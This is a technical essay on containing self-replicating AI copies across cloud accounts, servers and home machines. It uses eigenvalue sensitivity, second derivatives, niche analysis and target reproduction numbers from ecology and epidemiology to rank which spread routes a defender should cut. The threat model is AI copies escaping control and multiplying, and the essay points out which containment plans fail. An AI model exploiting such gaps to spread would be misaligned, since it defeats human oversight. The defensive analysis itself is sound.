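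The formula is most convenient when the defender chooses the target λ first. With λ = 1, the required change in any entry is δ = 1/G_ji, so inverting one matrix gives the answer for every route. For the networked and isolated agents, (I − A)⁻¹ is

| | N | S |
|---|---|---|
| N | −6.667 | −6.667 |
| S | −4.848 | −3.030 |

For the N-to-S route, the source j is N and the destination i is S, so the relevant number is in row N and column S. Its reciprocal is −0.15, as before, and the reciprocal for N-to-N is the same. The reciprocals for S-to-N and S-to-S are −0.206 and −0.330, which match the percentages in the threshold table.

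A cut can't be larger than the rate itself. In the three-platform example, bringing λ to 1 through the home-to-cloud route alone would take a cut of 0.145, but the rate is only 0.1, so even closing that route can't stop the growth. Cutting the cloud-to-server rate by 0.267, or 24%, can stop it.

Second, the defender has to recalculate λ after the cut, because the formula holds for every eigenvalue, not just the dominant one. Suppose two platforms have within-platform rates of 1.5 and 1.2, and both crossing rates are 0.5. The formula gives a cut of 0.3 in one crossing rate, which makes one eigenvalue equal to 1. The other eigenvalue is 1.7, so the population still grows by 70% a generation.

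The same approach works for the early phase of an outbreak, before growth settles. Stott, Hodgson and Townley derive a transfer function for population inertia, which measures how much larger or smaller a population becomes because it did not start in its stable distribution. A deep cut can also change inertia, which the ordinary sensitivities of λ don't measure.

### Second derivatives

The transfer function handles one entry at a time. The second derivative of λ can also improve on the straight line, by measuring how quickly each sensitivity changes as the rates change. A positive value means the sensitivity to a rate shrinks as the defender lowers that rate, and a negative value means the sensitivity grows.

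Caswell (1996), in *Second Derivatives of Population Growth Rate*, derived a formula for the second derivatives that works for any population matrix. Sensitivities depend on the eigenvectors, so the second derivatives depend on how the eigenvectors respond to a change. According to Shyu and Caswell (2014), in *Calculating second derivatives of population growth rates for ecology and evolution*, the original calculation was awkward and error-prone because it needed every eigenvalue and eigenvector of the matrix. Their version is easier to program, and it also works for a control that changes several rates at once and for growth per generation as well as per fixed period. Jones, in *secder*, documents a popbio package function that calculates the second derivatives for a chosen matrix entry.

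For the networked and isolated agents, the second derivatives are 0.461 for each within-class rate, −0.633 for N-to-S and −0.335 for S-to-N. A second-order forecast adds half the second derivative times the square of the cut:

| Route closed | Straight line | Second-order forecast | Exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| N to N | 0.603 | 0.733 | 0.745 |
| N to S | 0.869 | 0.818 | 0.750 |
| S to N | 0.869 | 0.818 | 0.750 |
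| S to S | 0.936 | 0.983 | 0.976 |

The correction removes most of the error for the within-class routes but less than half of it for the crossing routes. The slope for N-to-S rises from 0.56 at the start to 0.76 halfway and 1.83 at closure, and a measurement at the starting point can't capture that late steepening. For the cloud-to-server route in the three-platform example, the correction only moves the forecast from 0.660 to 0.695, while the exact value is 0.900.

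Shyu and Caswell warn that adding the second-derivative term can make a forecast worse. If the defender has a complete matrix and knows which cut to test, recalculating λ is easier and gives an exact answer. Second derivatives are more useful for seeing how one cut changes the value of another.

### Cuts in the same loop

Suppose the defender has already closed N-to-S. The S-to-N rate is still 0.55 in the matrix, and its original sensitivity was 0.406. But closing S-to-N as well leaves λ at 0.750, because closing N-to-S already broke the round trip between the classes. Adding the two forecasts together would have given a λ of 0.646.

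After a smaller cut to one route, cutting the other still lowers λ, but by less than it would have before. λ depends on the two crossing rates only through their product, so halving both has the same effect as cutting either one by 75%. Halving either rate lowers λ by 0.128, from 1.092 to 0.964, and then halving the other lowers it by only 0.086, to 0.878.

The equal elasticities of the two crossing routes suggest this overlap. *Patterns and rules for sensitivity and elasticity in population projection matrices* (Carslake, Townley and Hodgson, 2009) notes that rates belonging to the same life-cycle loops always have equal elasticities. Equal elasticities don't prove that two routes are in one loop, but they are a good reason to check. Closing both routes may still be justified if the defender doubts that the first closure will hold.

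Within-class routes interact in the other direction, so closing both lowers λ by more than the sum of the separate reductions. Closing N-to-N alone lowers λ by 0.347 and closing S-to-S alone lowers it by 0.117, a total of 0.464, while closing both lowers it by 0.623, to 0.469. When only one route is closed, the population shifts towards the class where agents can still compromise others in their own class. Closing the second route stops that spread too.

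The second derivatives show both effects before anyone makes a cut. The mixed second derivative measures how the sensitivity to one rate changes as another rate changes. It is 0.555 for the two crossing rates, and the positive sign means that cutting one makes the other less valuable to cut. For the two within-class rates it is −0.461, so cutting either makes the other more valuable to cut.

When a plan changes many rates, these errors can partly cancel. The controlled version of the example in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lowers all four rates, three of them by 70% or more. The straight line still gives a λ of 0.355, close to the exact 0.381, because its errors for the within-class and crossing routes have opposite signs. A defender who tested the straight line on this plan would trust it too much, because it is much less accurate when a plan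 closes a single route.

### How often the straight line fails

Ecologists differ in how much they emphasize this problem. Shyu and Caswell say that the linear approximation is often very accurate even for quite large changes. In *Nonlinearity in eigenvalue-perturbation curves of simulated population projection matrices*, Carslake, Townley and Hodgson (2008) conclude that nonlinear calculations should always back up management advice based on sensitivity or elasticity.

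In their 2008 study, Carslake and colleagues tested simulated matrices rather than field data. According to their 2009 paper, which used the same set, they generated 9,000 random matrices for each combination of seven life-cycle structures and five sizes, from two stages to eight. They kept the rates within biologically realistic limits, with an average λ of about 1. In the 2008 study, both the strength and the direction of the curvature varied systematically with an entry's position in the matrix.

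Errors that differ between routes are a serious problem for a ranking because they can change the order. If every forecast were 10% too optimistic, the order would stay the same. The simulations don't show how often the order changes in real populations, because the researchers chose matrices to cover what is possible rather than what is typical. They also left out some of the highest birth rates found in nature and the tendency for high birth rates to go with low survival.

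Crouse and colleagues halved first-year survival in the loggerhead turtle model, which is based on field data, and λ fell to 0.91. The straight-line forecast is about 0.92, close enough for most purposes. But first-year survival has little effect on λ at any level, so this is an easy case for the forecast.

The straight-line estimate is probably most reliable when growth depends on many routes that each contribute a little, because closing one hardly changes w and v. It is least reliable when a few routes account for most of the growth, as in the N and S example, where one route has an elasticity of 0.448. Nobody knows which case a matrix for AI copies would resemble. A computer can quickly recalculate λ for every proposed cut, so sensitivities are best used to draw up a shortlist, and exact values of λ to choose from it.

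### A forecast with a guaranteed direction of error

There is another way to extend the ranking to large cuts, which uses elasticities instead of sensitivities. If an elasticity is 0.204, a 1% cut multiplies λ by about 0.99 to the power of 0.204. Applying the same rule to a cut of any size gives

forecast λ = λ × r^e

where r is the fraction of the rate that remains and e is the elasticity. For several cuts, the defender multiplies by one such factor for each.

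Halving the N-to-S rate gives a power-law forecast of 1.092 × 0.5^0.204 = 0.948 and a straight-line forecast of 0.981. The exact value, 0.964, lies between them.

The elasticity forecast is never higher than the exact value. A theorem that J. F. C. Kingman published in 1961, and for which Nussbaum gives a newer proof, implies that log λ is a convex function of the logarithms of the matrix entries. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, and the elasticity forecast is the tangent on a logarithmic scale. Extrapolating elasticities can therefore overstate the reduction in λ but never understate it. This holds for within-platform and between-platform rates, for any number of platforms and for any combination of changes.

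The theorem is easier to understand in terms of lines of descent, which are the possible sequences of routes. The number of agents compromised after many generations is a sum over these sequences, each contributing the product of its rates. When a defender cuts the N-to-S rate, contributions shrink most for sequences that use that route many times, so sequences that rarely use it make up more of the remaining total. The route's share of the steps, which is its elasticity, therefore falls from 0.204 to 0.157 after a 50% cut and to 0.064 after a 90% cut.

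Each further 1% cut in N-to-S lowers λ by a smaller percentage, because 1% of a smaller rate is a smaller amount and the rate shrinks faster than its sensitivity grows. This is consistent with the earlier finding that deeper cuts are more effective, which measured the effect per unit of rate removed.

Nussbaum also identifies the cases in which the elasticity forecast is exact. One is when every rate is cut by the same percentage. Another is when the changes cancel out around every loop. For example, halving N-to-S while doubling S-to-N leaves λ at 1.092.

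The forecast is far too low for very deep cuts. If the defender closes a route, r is zero and so is the forecast, even if copies still spread by other routes. The defender can still use the forecast to rule out plans that are too weak, without further calculation. A 40% cut in S-to-S gives a forecast of 1.015, and since the exact λ can't be lower than that, the cut can't stop the growth. A 50% cut gives a forecast of 0.989, which looks sufficient because it is below 1, but the exact λ is 1.025. The defender therefore has to recalculate λ before relying on a plan like this one.

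## When a second group of platforms takes over the growth

The errors in the previous section came from the way λ curves as a single rate falls. A much larger error is possible when platforms form niches, groups that exchange many copies with each other and few with the rest. The fastest-growing niche dominates both the stable distribution w and the reproductive value v, so a slower niche has almost no weight in the ranking, even if it could grow on its own. If the defender suppresses the fastest niche, the slower one then determines λ.

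### Two niches with few links

In this constructed example, each step is one generation of copying. Platforms 1 and 2, which could be accounts with two cloud providers, form niche 1. Platforms 3 and 4, which could be company servers and home machines, form niche 2.

| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| to 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
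| to 3 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| to 4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Niche 1 has a λ of 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10 on its own, and niche 2 has 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05, so both are supercritical. The weak links between them raise the overall λ only slightly, to 1.102.

Without links, niche 1 would gain nearly 5% on niche 2 every generation, and niche 2's share of the copies would shrink towards zero. The few copies that arrive from niche 1 stop this decline, and each niche 2 platform settles at 0.19 times the size of a niche 1 platform. This ratio is roughly the link strength (0.01 copies per generation from each niche 1 copy) divided by the gap between the two growth factors (0.05). Because the rates are the same in both directions, a niche 2 copy also has 0.19 times the reproductive value of a niche 1 copy.

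A route inside niche 2 has fewer copies at its source and a lower reproductive value at its destination than a route inside niche 1, so its sensitivity is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 1/27, as large. The sensitivity is 0.482 for every entry in niche 1 and 0.018 for every entry in niche 2.

### Cutting only the faster niche

A defender who follows this ranking might close both mutual routes in niche 1, removing a total rate of 0.60. The straight-line forecast for λ is 1.102 − 0.60 × 0.482 = 0.813, well below the threshold, but the exact value is 1.050. Growth only slows from 10% to 5% a generation.

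The next table shows what happens as the defender gradually lowers the two mutual rates in niche 1.

| Each mutual rate in niche 1 | Forecast λ | Exact λ | Sensitivity in niche 1 | Sensitivity in niche 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.102 | 1.102 | 0.482 | 0.018 |
| 0.25 | 1.054 | 1.060 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.20 | 1.006 | 1.052 | 0.018 | 0.482 |
| 0.10 | 0.909 | 1.051 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| 0 | 0.813 | 1.050 | 0.001 | 0.499 |

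At 0.25 the two niches are equally important. At 0.20 the ranking has reversed, and λ is 27 times as sensitive to routes in niche 2 as to routes in niche 1. Removing the remaining 0.20 from each niche 1 route lowers λ by only 0.0015.

The defender could instead lower the mutual rates to 0.18 in niche 1 and 0.23 in niche 2. Each niche would then have a λ of 0.98 on its own, and the overall λ would be 0.99. This plan would stop the growth by cutting rates by a total of 0.38 rather than 0.60.

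The original ranking gives no reason to include the cuts in niche 2, because by the linear estimate they lower λ by just 0.0025. But if the defender makes only the cuts in niche 1, λ is 1.051.

### The limit set by an untouched group

If a plan leaves every rate inside a group of platforms unchanged, including the within-platform rates, it cannot bring the overall λ below the λ that group has on its own. Copies in the group whose ancestors were also all in the group multiply by the group's own λ, whatever happens elsewhere, and copies that arrive from outside can only add to the total.

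Closing every route into and out of the group doesn't change this. The group can be any set of platforms, not just a niche. If it is a single platform, the limit is its within-platform rate, as with the home machines in the previous section.

A defender can use this rule before estimating any costs. A plan will fail if it leaves a supercritical group untouched, no matter how much it cuts spread elsewhere.

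But, as with single platforms, bringing each niche's λ below 1 separately may not be enough. With mutual rates of 0.195 in niche 1 and 0.245 in niche 2, each niche has a λ of 0.995 on its own, but the links between them raise the overall λ to 1.005. The defender needs to calculate λ for each niche and for the whole matrix, before and after the planned cuts.

### The second eigenvalue as a warning

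The second eigenvalue of the four-platform matrix is 1.048, close to the dominant eigenvalue of 1.102. When links between niches are weak, the largest eigenvalues of the whole matrix are close to the niches' own values of λ. A second eigenvalue near the first then means that a modest cut to the dominant niche's growth could leave another niche growing fastest, and a second eigenvalue above 1 means that the other niche could keep growing.

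If the second eigenvalue is real and above 1, and every platform can be reached from every other, the matrix must contain two groups that share no platforms, each with a λ of its own at least as large as the second eigenvalue. The signs in the second right eigenvector identify the groups. In the example, that eigenvector is (−0.19, −0.19, 1, 1), which separates niche 1 from niche 2.

This works because, when we multiply the eigenvector by the matrix, platforms with negative entries can only reduce the results for platforms with positive entries. The positive group on its own must therefore grow by a factor of at least the second eigenvalue. Reversing all the signs proves the same for the negative group.

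A second eigenvalue below 1 does not guarantee safety, though. The next table shows what happens after the defender closes both mutual routes in niche 1, for different strengths of the links between the niches.

| Each rate between niches | λ before | Second eigenvalue before | Sensitivity in niche 1 relative to niche 2 | Forecast λ after | Exact λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.178 | 0.972 | 1.6 times | 0.992 | 1.085 |
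| 0.005 | 1.102 | 1.048 | 27 times | 0.813 | 1.050 |
| 0.0005 | 1.100 | 1.050 | 2,500 times | 0.800 | 1.050 |

With the strongest links, the second eigenvalue is below 1 and the ranking is fairly even, but the same plan still fails. Niche 2 on its own has a λ of 1.05 in every row, so calculating it directly would reveal the problem each time.

Close eigenvalues also make the population slow to settle. If an outbreak starts with 100 copies in niche 2, that niche holds most of the copies until generation 41, when niche 1 catches up and the expected total is about 1,700. Until then, a defender who follows the ranking puts almost all the effort into niche 1, where there are fewer copies. The sensitivities correctly describe the settled population, but a defender may have to act long before it settles.

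Some algorithms for choosing cuts are designed to lower several eigenvalues together, because those smaller than the largest can still sustain spread in parts of a network. *Optimal Intervention on Weighted Networks via Edge Centrality* (Li, Eliassi-Rad and Zhang, 2023) presents one such algorithm.

### Groups with no links at all

If the rates between the niches are all zero, the overall λ is the larger of the two separate values, 1.10. Both eigenvectors are zero throughout niche 2, so every route inside it has a sensitivity of zero. This is correct, since a small cut in niche 2 wouldn't change the overall λ. But niche 2 still grows by 5% a generation, and would keep growing at that rate even if the defender eliminated every copy in niche 1.

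Artzy-Randrup and Stone show that a network of habitats can be divided into components whose return loops don't overlap, and that the component with the largest eigenvalue completely determines whether the population persists. One persistent component may be enough for a conservationist to save a species, but a defender trying to contain AI copies has to make every component subcritical.

A reproductive value of zero can also mislead when links run in only one direction. If copies spread from niche 1 to niche 2 at the original rates but never spread back, niche 2 eventually holds a sixth of all copies. Its reproductive value is still zero, because the descendants of its copies never reach niche 1, which grows faster. But unlike the home machines in the first section, niche 2 can sustain an outbreak by itself, so the defender can't ignore a platform just because its reproductive value is zero.

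If two unconnected niches have exactly the same λ, the ranking is undefined. Any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so software could give all the weight to either niche or split it between them. Cutting rates in only one niche would not lower the overall λ.

### Concentrated eigenvectors in larger networks

Physicists say an eigenvector is localised when its weight is concentrated on a few parts of a network. Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Localization and spreading of diseases in complex networks*, using a model where people can catch a disease again after recovering. They measured localisation by scaling the eigenvector so that its squared entries add up to 1, then adding up the fourth powers of the entries. The reciprocal of that sum is roughly the number of people who carry most of the eigenvector's weight.

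In a collaboration network of 40,421 condensed-matter physicists, weighted by how strongly each pair was connected, the sum was 0.34, which means that about three people accounted for most of the eigenvector. It was centred on two physicists whose link had a weight of 34.3, compared with an average of 0.51. When every link was counted equally, the sum fell to 0.008, equivalent to about 120 people. A network of astrophysicists, also weighted, showed no localisation because none of its links was strong enough to produce it.

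A defender can make a similar calculation for a transfer matrix by dividing each platform's v_i w_i by the total, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the reciprocal. This gives about 2.1 for the four-platform example, so the ranking mainly concerns two platforms.

Goltsev and colleagues also simulated a network of 100,000 people with a few highly connected hubs. The largest eigenvalue was 18.47, and its eigenvector was concentrated on a hub with 323 links. The second eigenvector was concentrated on another hub, with 254 links. The third, with an eigenvalue of 15.3, was spread across the network.

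Each infected person recovers at a rate of 1, so the disease can persist if the infection rate per link is above 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, or 0.054 here. Because the matrix is symmetric, removing two people can't bring its largest eigenvalue below the original third-largest. Removing both hubs could therefore raise the threshold to 0.065 at most. At any higher infection rate the disease would persist without them, even though nearly all the original eigenvector's weight is on the first hub and its neighbours.

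Localisation doesn't always mean a large outbreak is coming. Just above the threshold, the disease in this model stays on a few people, because each can be infected only once at a time. But a platform in a transfer matrix usually contains many machines, so copies could multiply for much longer before running out of room.

*Distinct types of eigenvector localization in networks* (2015) adds an intermediate case, in which an eigenvector is concentrated on a group that grows with the network but makes up a shrinking share of it. *Mesoscale community organization governs epidemic onset and spread in metapopulations* (2025) finds that communities with above-average internal connectivity are the main drivers of an epidemic. This helps predict where growth is fastest, but a less connected community may still be able to sustain one by itself.

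### Damaging a habitat patch or removing it

Ecologists have faced the same choice between small and large changes in studying metapopulations, which are sets of local populations linked by movement. *Habitat destruction, habitat restoration and eigenvector–eigenvalue relations* (Ovaskainen, 2003) distinguishes the gradual deterioration of a habitat patch from its destruction. Ordinary sensitivities measure the effect of deterioration. Destruction deletes a whole row and column of the matrix, so Ovaskainen derived separate formulas for it, including for matrices in which movement between two patches differs by direction.

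One such result is a rule used in *Metapopulation Persistence in Random Fragmented Landscapes* (Grilli, Barabás and Allesina, 2015). For a symmetric matrix, removing patch i lowers the dominant eigenvalue by a fraction of about w_i², if w is scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. The rule fails badly in the two-niche example. For platform 1, w_i² is 0.482, so the rule predicts that removing the platform would lower λ by 48%, to 0.571. In fact λ falls by less than 5%, to 1.050, because niche 2 takes over. The paper's matrices have zeros on the diagonal, but the result is the same if all the growth comes from mutual rates of 1.10 in niche 1 and 1.05 in niche 2.

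Their simulations suggest this is most likely to matter when each patch can reach few others. When each patch could reach many others, all patches were about equally important. Below a critical number of reachable patches, a small cluster suddenly accounted for most of the eigenvector. The ecological model is mathematically identical to the disease model with repeated infection, so the same pattern can occur in an unwanted population.

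A patch's importance also depends on the goal. *How much does an individual habitat fragment contribute to metapopulation dynamics* (Ovaskainen and Hanski, 2003) compares four measures: the patch's contribution to the dominant eigenvalue, population size, expected time until extinction and later colonisation. In the two-niche example, eliminating niche 2 would lower λ by only 0.002 but remove 16% of the settled population. A defender who mainly wants to limit damage over the next few generations might reasonably give niche 2 a higher priority than its place in the ranking suggests.

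The four measures differ most between patches when a species is close to extinction, because it then survives only in the best parts of the landscape. An outbreak of AI copies that had filled most platforms might also shrink to a few as containment began to work. The defender would then have to find out which platforms those were, since they might not be the ones that had held the most copies before.

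Some field evidence supports calculating λ separately for each group. In *Extinction threshold in metapopulation models* (2003), Ovaskainen and Hanski calculated the dominant eigenvalue for each network of meadows in Finland's Åland Islands from the size and position of its patches. The eigenvalues successfully ranked the networks by how widely the Glanville fritillary butterfly occurred in them, and many networks were below the apparent extinction threshold. The same approach worked for the three-toed woodpecker.

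Conservationists also use the dominant eigenvectors to choose sites. *Optimal networks of nature reserves can be found through eigenvalue perturbation theory* (Nilsson Jacobi and Jonsson, 2011) selects marine reserves that are both strong sources and strong recipients of larvae, where v_i and w_i are both high. *Extending networks of protected areas to optimize connectivity and population growth rate* (Andrello, Nilsson Jacobi and colleagues, 2014) shows that this method can neglect a whole group of sites if it uses only the dominant eigenvalue.

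Andrello and colleagues invented an example with two nearly separate clusters, whose eigenvalues are 1.464 and 1.775. The three sites in the faster-growing cluster score 0.277, 0.425 and 0.281, while both sites in the slower one score about 0.00001. Choosing two reserves by these scores would put both in the faster-growing cluster. When the researchers analysed each cluster's matrix separately, the sites in the slower cluster scored 0.625 and 0.375, and the researchers chose one reserve in each cluster. They warn that clusters are usually much harder to identify from a matrix than in this example.

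In the same matrix, removing the highest-scoring site would lower the faster cluster's eigenvalue from 1.775 to 1.18, but the overall eigenvalue would fall only to about 1.46 because of the slower cluster.

Andrello also wrote *protectedAreaSelection*, a function for the reserve method. By default, it calculates all the eigenvalues and selects at most 20 sites from each subpopulation. According to its documentation, the theory assumes that protection has a small effect, but larger values also give good results. This is plausible for reserves. If protection raises a site's within-site rate, a straight-line estimate can only underestimate the benefit, and strengthening the fastest cluster can't make another cluster the fastest. If a cut lowers that rate, the estimate can overstate the benefit, and weakening the fastest cluster can leave another one growing fastest.

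Another approach is to simulate the removal of whole patches. Watson, Siegel and colleagues (2011) did this in *Identifying critical regions in small-world marine metapopulations*, using larval movements estimated from ocean circulation models. They identified a set of highly connected hub populations whose removal disrupted the network most. The equivalent test for a matrix of AI platforms is to delete each platform or niche in turn and recalculate λ.

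The ranking of habitats in real migration networks can also depend on the size of the change. *Quantifying the contribution of habitats and pathways to a spatially structured population* shows this in a case study of eastern monarch butterflies, comparing changes that range from slight damage to complete removal. With complete removal, the most important habitats for short-term growth were those where every butterfly spends one season, presumably because the population has no route around them.

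## Choosing a combination of large cuts

Every large cut changes the ranking, so a defender can't plan several of them by working down the original list. The defender can instead test every combination, build one up step by step, or solve an optimization problem. These methods offer different guarantees. Before starting any of them, it helps to check whether a proposed set of cuts can stop the growth at all, which takes only one calculation.

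### The target reproduction number

*Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control* (Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche, 2013) introduced the target reproduction number, T, for controls that affect only some routes of infection. One of its examples is a measure that reduces the spread of Nipah virus among pigs but not among bats or humans.

To calculate T, split the matrix A into C, which contains the entries to be cut, and B, which contains everything else. If the dominant eigenvalue of B is below 1, T is the dominant eigenvalue of

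C(I − B)⁻¹

Cutting every entry in C by the fraction 1 − 1/T then brings λ to exactly 1. To see why, suppose that dividing C by some number τ gives a matrix with a λ of 1 and right eigenvector x:

x = Bx + Cx/τ

Moving Bx to the left gives (I − B)x = Cx/τ. If y stands for (I − B)x, this becomes

τy = C(I − B)⁻¹y

so τ is an eigenvalue of C(I − B)⁻¹. It is the dominant one, because y has no negative entries.

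When the defender cuts a single route, T is the average number of further uses that each use of the route leads to. Take the earlier example of networked agents (N) and isolated agents (S), where each step is one generation and λ is 1.092, and suppose the defender cuts only the N-to-S route. One use of that route compromises one isolated agent. That agent and its isolated successors number 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82, and they compromise 1.82 × 0.55 = 1 networked agent. That agent and its networked successors number 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4, and they use the N-to-S route 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 times. T is therefore 1.6, and the defender has to block 1 − 1/1.6 = 37.5% of the route's uses.

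For the N-to-N route, T is

0.75 × 0.55 / (0.55 − 0.22) = 1.25

so a 20% cut is enough. The next table gives the results for these and other sets of routes.

| Routes cut | T | Cut needed in each | Total rate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N to N | 1.25 | 20.0% | 0.150 |
| N to S | 1.60 | 37.5% | 0.150 |
| S to N | 1.60 | 37.5% | 0.206 |
| S to S | 3.75 | 73.3% | 0.330 |
| Both crossing routes | 1.26 | 20.9% | 0.199 |
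| Both within-class routes | 1.17 | 14.4% | 0.173 |
| Both routes leaving N | 1.15 | 13.0% | 0.150 |
| All four | 1.09 | 8.5% | 0.182 |

The single-route cuts match the exact values calculated earlier. Shuai and colleagues prove that adding routes to the target set always lowers the percentage cut needed, but it doesn't always lower the total amount removed. For example, cutting both crossing routes removes more in total than cutting N-to-S alone.

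### When no cut is deep enough

If the dominant eigenvalue of B is above 1, the copies will keep multiplying even if the defender closes every route in C. *Structure of epidemic models* gives the simplest case, in which one of two groups can sustain the infection by itself and the controls apply only to the other. Closing only the mutual routes in the faster of the two niches failed for the same reason.

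A defender may also be able to control only part of a rate. *A general theory for target reproduction numbers* (Lewis, Shuai and van den Driessche) allows for this by dividing a single entry between B and C. Suppose that a filter covers only 0.30 of the N-to-N rate of 0.75. T is then 2, so the filter has to block half of what it covers. If it covers only 0.12, even a perfect filter leaves the rate at 0.63, above the 0.60 at which growth stops.

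The same theory explains why a weekly matrix and a generation matrix give different values of λ for the same outbreak. The weekly λ is the target reproduction number for cutting both copying and survival, and the generation λ is the target reproduction number for cutting copying alone. In the cloud-and-server example, the weekly λ is 1.100 and the generation λ is 1.304. A defender who can prevent new copies but can't remove old ones therefore has to prevent 1 − 1/1.304 = 23% of all copying.

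Controlling a low percentage of a target group can still require a lot of work if the group is large. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* therefore multiplies 1 − 1/T by the group's share of the population when comparing which groups to immunize or isolate. For AI copies, a defender could multiply 1 − 1/T by the number of accounts or machines that need the control.

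### Splitting effort between two controls

Lewis and colleagues also work out when to combine two controls and when to use only one. They assume that each control lowers every rate into one group by the same percentage, that its cost is proportional to that percentage, and that both within-group rates are below 1. If the product of the crossing rates is larger than the product of the within-group rates, one control alone is always cheapest. Otherwise, a mix can be cheaper if the two costs are similar enough.

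For networked and isolated agents, the within-class product is 0.3375 and the crossing product is 0.22, so a mix of the two controls is possible. Stricter admission would have to block 13.0% of compromises into N or 24.8% of those into S. But by Lewis and colleagues' formula, a mix is cheapest only when blocking one percent into S costs between 0.50 and 0.55 times as much as blocking one percent into N. Outside that range, the defender should use only the control that is cheaper on its own.

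When the links between groups are weaker, a mix of controls is cheapest over a much wider range of cost ratios. In a constructed example with within-group rates of 0.95 and crossing rates of 0.10, a mix is cheapest unless one control costs more than about three times as much as the other. At equal costs, the best plan blocks 4.8% of transfers into each group, a total of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 13.0 percentage points using one control alone.

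### Testing every package

With more controls, the most reliable method is to list every feasible package, calculate the new matrix for each, and find its λ. The cheapest package with a λ below 1 is then the best one on the list, if the rates and costs are correct.

The number of packages limits this method. Twenty on-off controls make about a million packages, which a computer doing 10,000 calculations a second would test in under two minutes. Forty controls make about a trillion, which would take nearly three and a half years.

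If every control only lowers rates, the defender can skip many of these combinations. When a combination fails, every smaller combination of the same controls also fails, and once one works, adding more controls only makes it more expensive. This shortcut isn't safe if a control blocks moves between platforms, since that can raise λ.

### Closing one route at a time

A quicker method, called a greedy method, is to test each route separately, close the one that lowers λ most, and repeat. It can miss the best pair of routes to close, even in a matrix with only two platforms.

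Suppose that both within-platform rates are 1.1 and both crossing rates are 0.6, and that the defender can close two routes:

| Routes closed | λ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.700 |
| One within-platform route | 1.364 |
| One crossing route | 1.100 |
| Both crossing routes | 1.100 |
| One within-platform and one crossing route | 1.100 |
| Both within-platform routes | 0.600 |

The greedy method closes a crossing route first because this lowers λ to 1.100. No second closure then helps, because at least one platform still sustains growth by itself. Closing both within-platform routes would have stopped the outbreak, but closing only one looks like a weaker first step than closing a crossing route.

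Surprisingly, the cruder elasticity ranking finds the right pair here. The within-platform routes have elasticities of 0.32 and the crossing routes 0.18, and after the defender closes one within-platform route, the other still ranks first. Recalculating λ exactly for every single closure can still miss the best pair because it looks only one step ahead.

### Small cuts with repeated re-ranking

The defender can make small cuts instead of closing whole routes. Each cut is made where it lowers λ most per unit of cost, and the defender recalculates the ranking after each one, stopping when λ is below 1. Recalculating keeps the ranking accurate when another niche becomes the main contributor to λ.

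In the two-niche example, where λ is 1.102, suppose that only the four mutual routes can be cut and that they are equally hard to cut. If the defender removes 0.01 at a time, the early cuts all fall on one route in the faster niche, because lowering one route of a pair makes λ more sensitive to that route and less sensitive to the other. Once the niches are about equal, the cuts alternate between them. After 29 cuts, λ is just below 1, with one route lowered from 0.30 to 0.12 and one in the other niche from 0.30 to 0.19. These cuts total 0.29, whereas lowering both routes in each niche equally would take a total of 0.34.

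However, repeated re-ranking doesn't always find the cheapest plan. In the matrix with within-platform rates of 1.1 and crossing rates of 0.6, all four sensitivities are 0.5. If removing one unit of rate costs 0.95 within a platform and 1 between platforms, the within-platform routes are slightly better value. They stay so as the defender cuts each in turn, until both rates have fallen to 0.4 and λ reaches 1, at a total cost of 1.33.

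The defender could instead close one crossing route and lower both within-platform rates to 1.0, which also brings λ to 1 but costs only 0.79. Repeated re-ranking misses this plan because cuts to a crossing route become more effective as they get deeper, and the method never cuts that route far enough for the greater effect to appear. Rerunning it from several starting points, each with a different route already closed, would catch this error.

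### Link removal in sixteen German states

Epidemiologists have tested similar methods on networks of places and people. In *Distributed Link Removal Strategy for Networked Meta-Population Epidemics*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used 25 days of reported COVID-19 infections and recoveries to estimate transmission between Germany's 16 federal states. Each entry in their matrix is a transmission rate divided by the recovery rate of the state that receives the infection. They aim to lower the matrix's dominant eigenvalue by removing a fixed number of links.

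One method scores each link by multiplying its rate by the left eigenvector's entry at its destination and the right eigenvector's entry at its source, which ranks links in the same order as elasticity. It uses linear extrapolation to estimate the effect of removing a whole link, so it has the same weaknesses as any first-order approximation. Liu and colleagues justify it for networks with a large gap between the leading eigenvalues, a condition that fails when there are two similar niches.

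Their method lowered the dominant eigenvalue much more than removing links at random. Recalculating the eigenvectors after every one or two removals gave similar results, and recalculating after every five or ten was only slightly worse. The method was most likely to remove links into Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. In a simulation, infections also fell faster with the chosen links removed.

Random removal is a weak comparison, though, and the study doesn't show how close the method came to the best set of links or whether it beat an equal cut across the whole network. The simulation used the same fitted model that had selected the links, and real infections fell faster than that model predicted for the network with no links removed. The results support re-ranking as a way to lower λ in a known matrix, but they are not evidence that closing those links would have had the predicted effect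 in Germany.

### Repeated re-ranking on eleven networks

Li and colleagues made a stronger comparison, using eleven weighted networks: airline routes, trust ratings on two websites, and movements of people in eight US cities between March and May 2020. Every method could remove 5% of the total link weight.

In each round, their algorithm scores the links and finds the closures that would use the whole budget on the highest-scoring ones. It then moves the current plan only part of the way towards those closures. Across the networks, simulated infections averaged 25.5% lower than with existing methods. The algorithm settled within 30 rounds on every network and took 17 on average.

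The results varied widely between cities. The next table gives simulated infections in thousands:

| Method | Chicago | Miami | New York | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1,858 | 752 | 3,146 | 41 |
| Equal percentage cut to every link | 1,762 | 671 | 2,996 | 41 |
| Larger percentage cuts to heavier links | 782 | 43 | 1,336 | 40 |
| Highest-scoring links, ranked once | 355 | 78 | 362 | 39 |
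| Repeated re-ranking | 166 | 8 | 301 | 39 |

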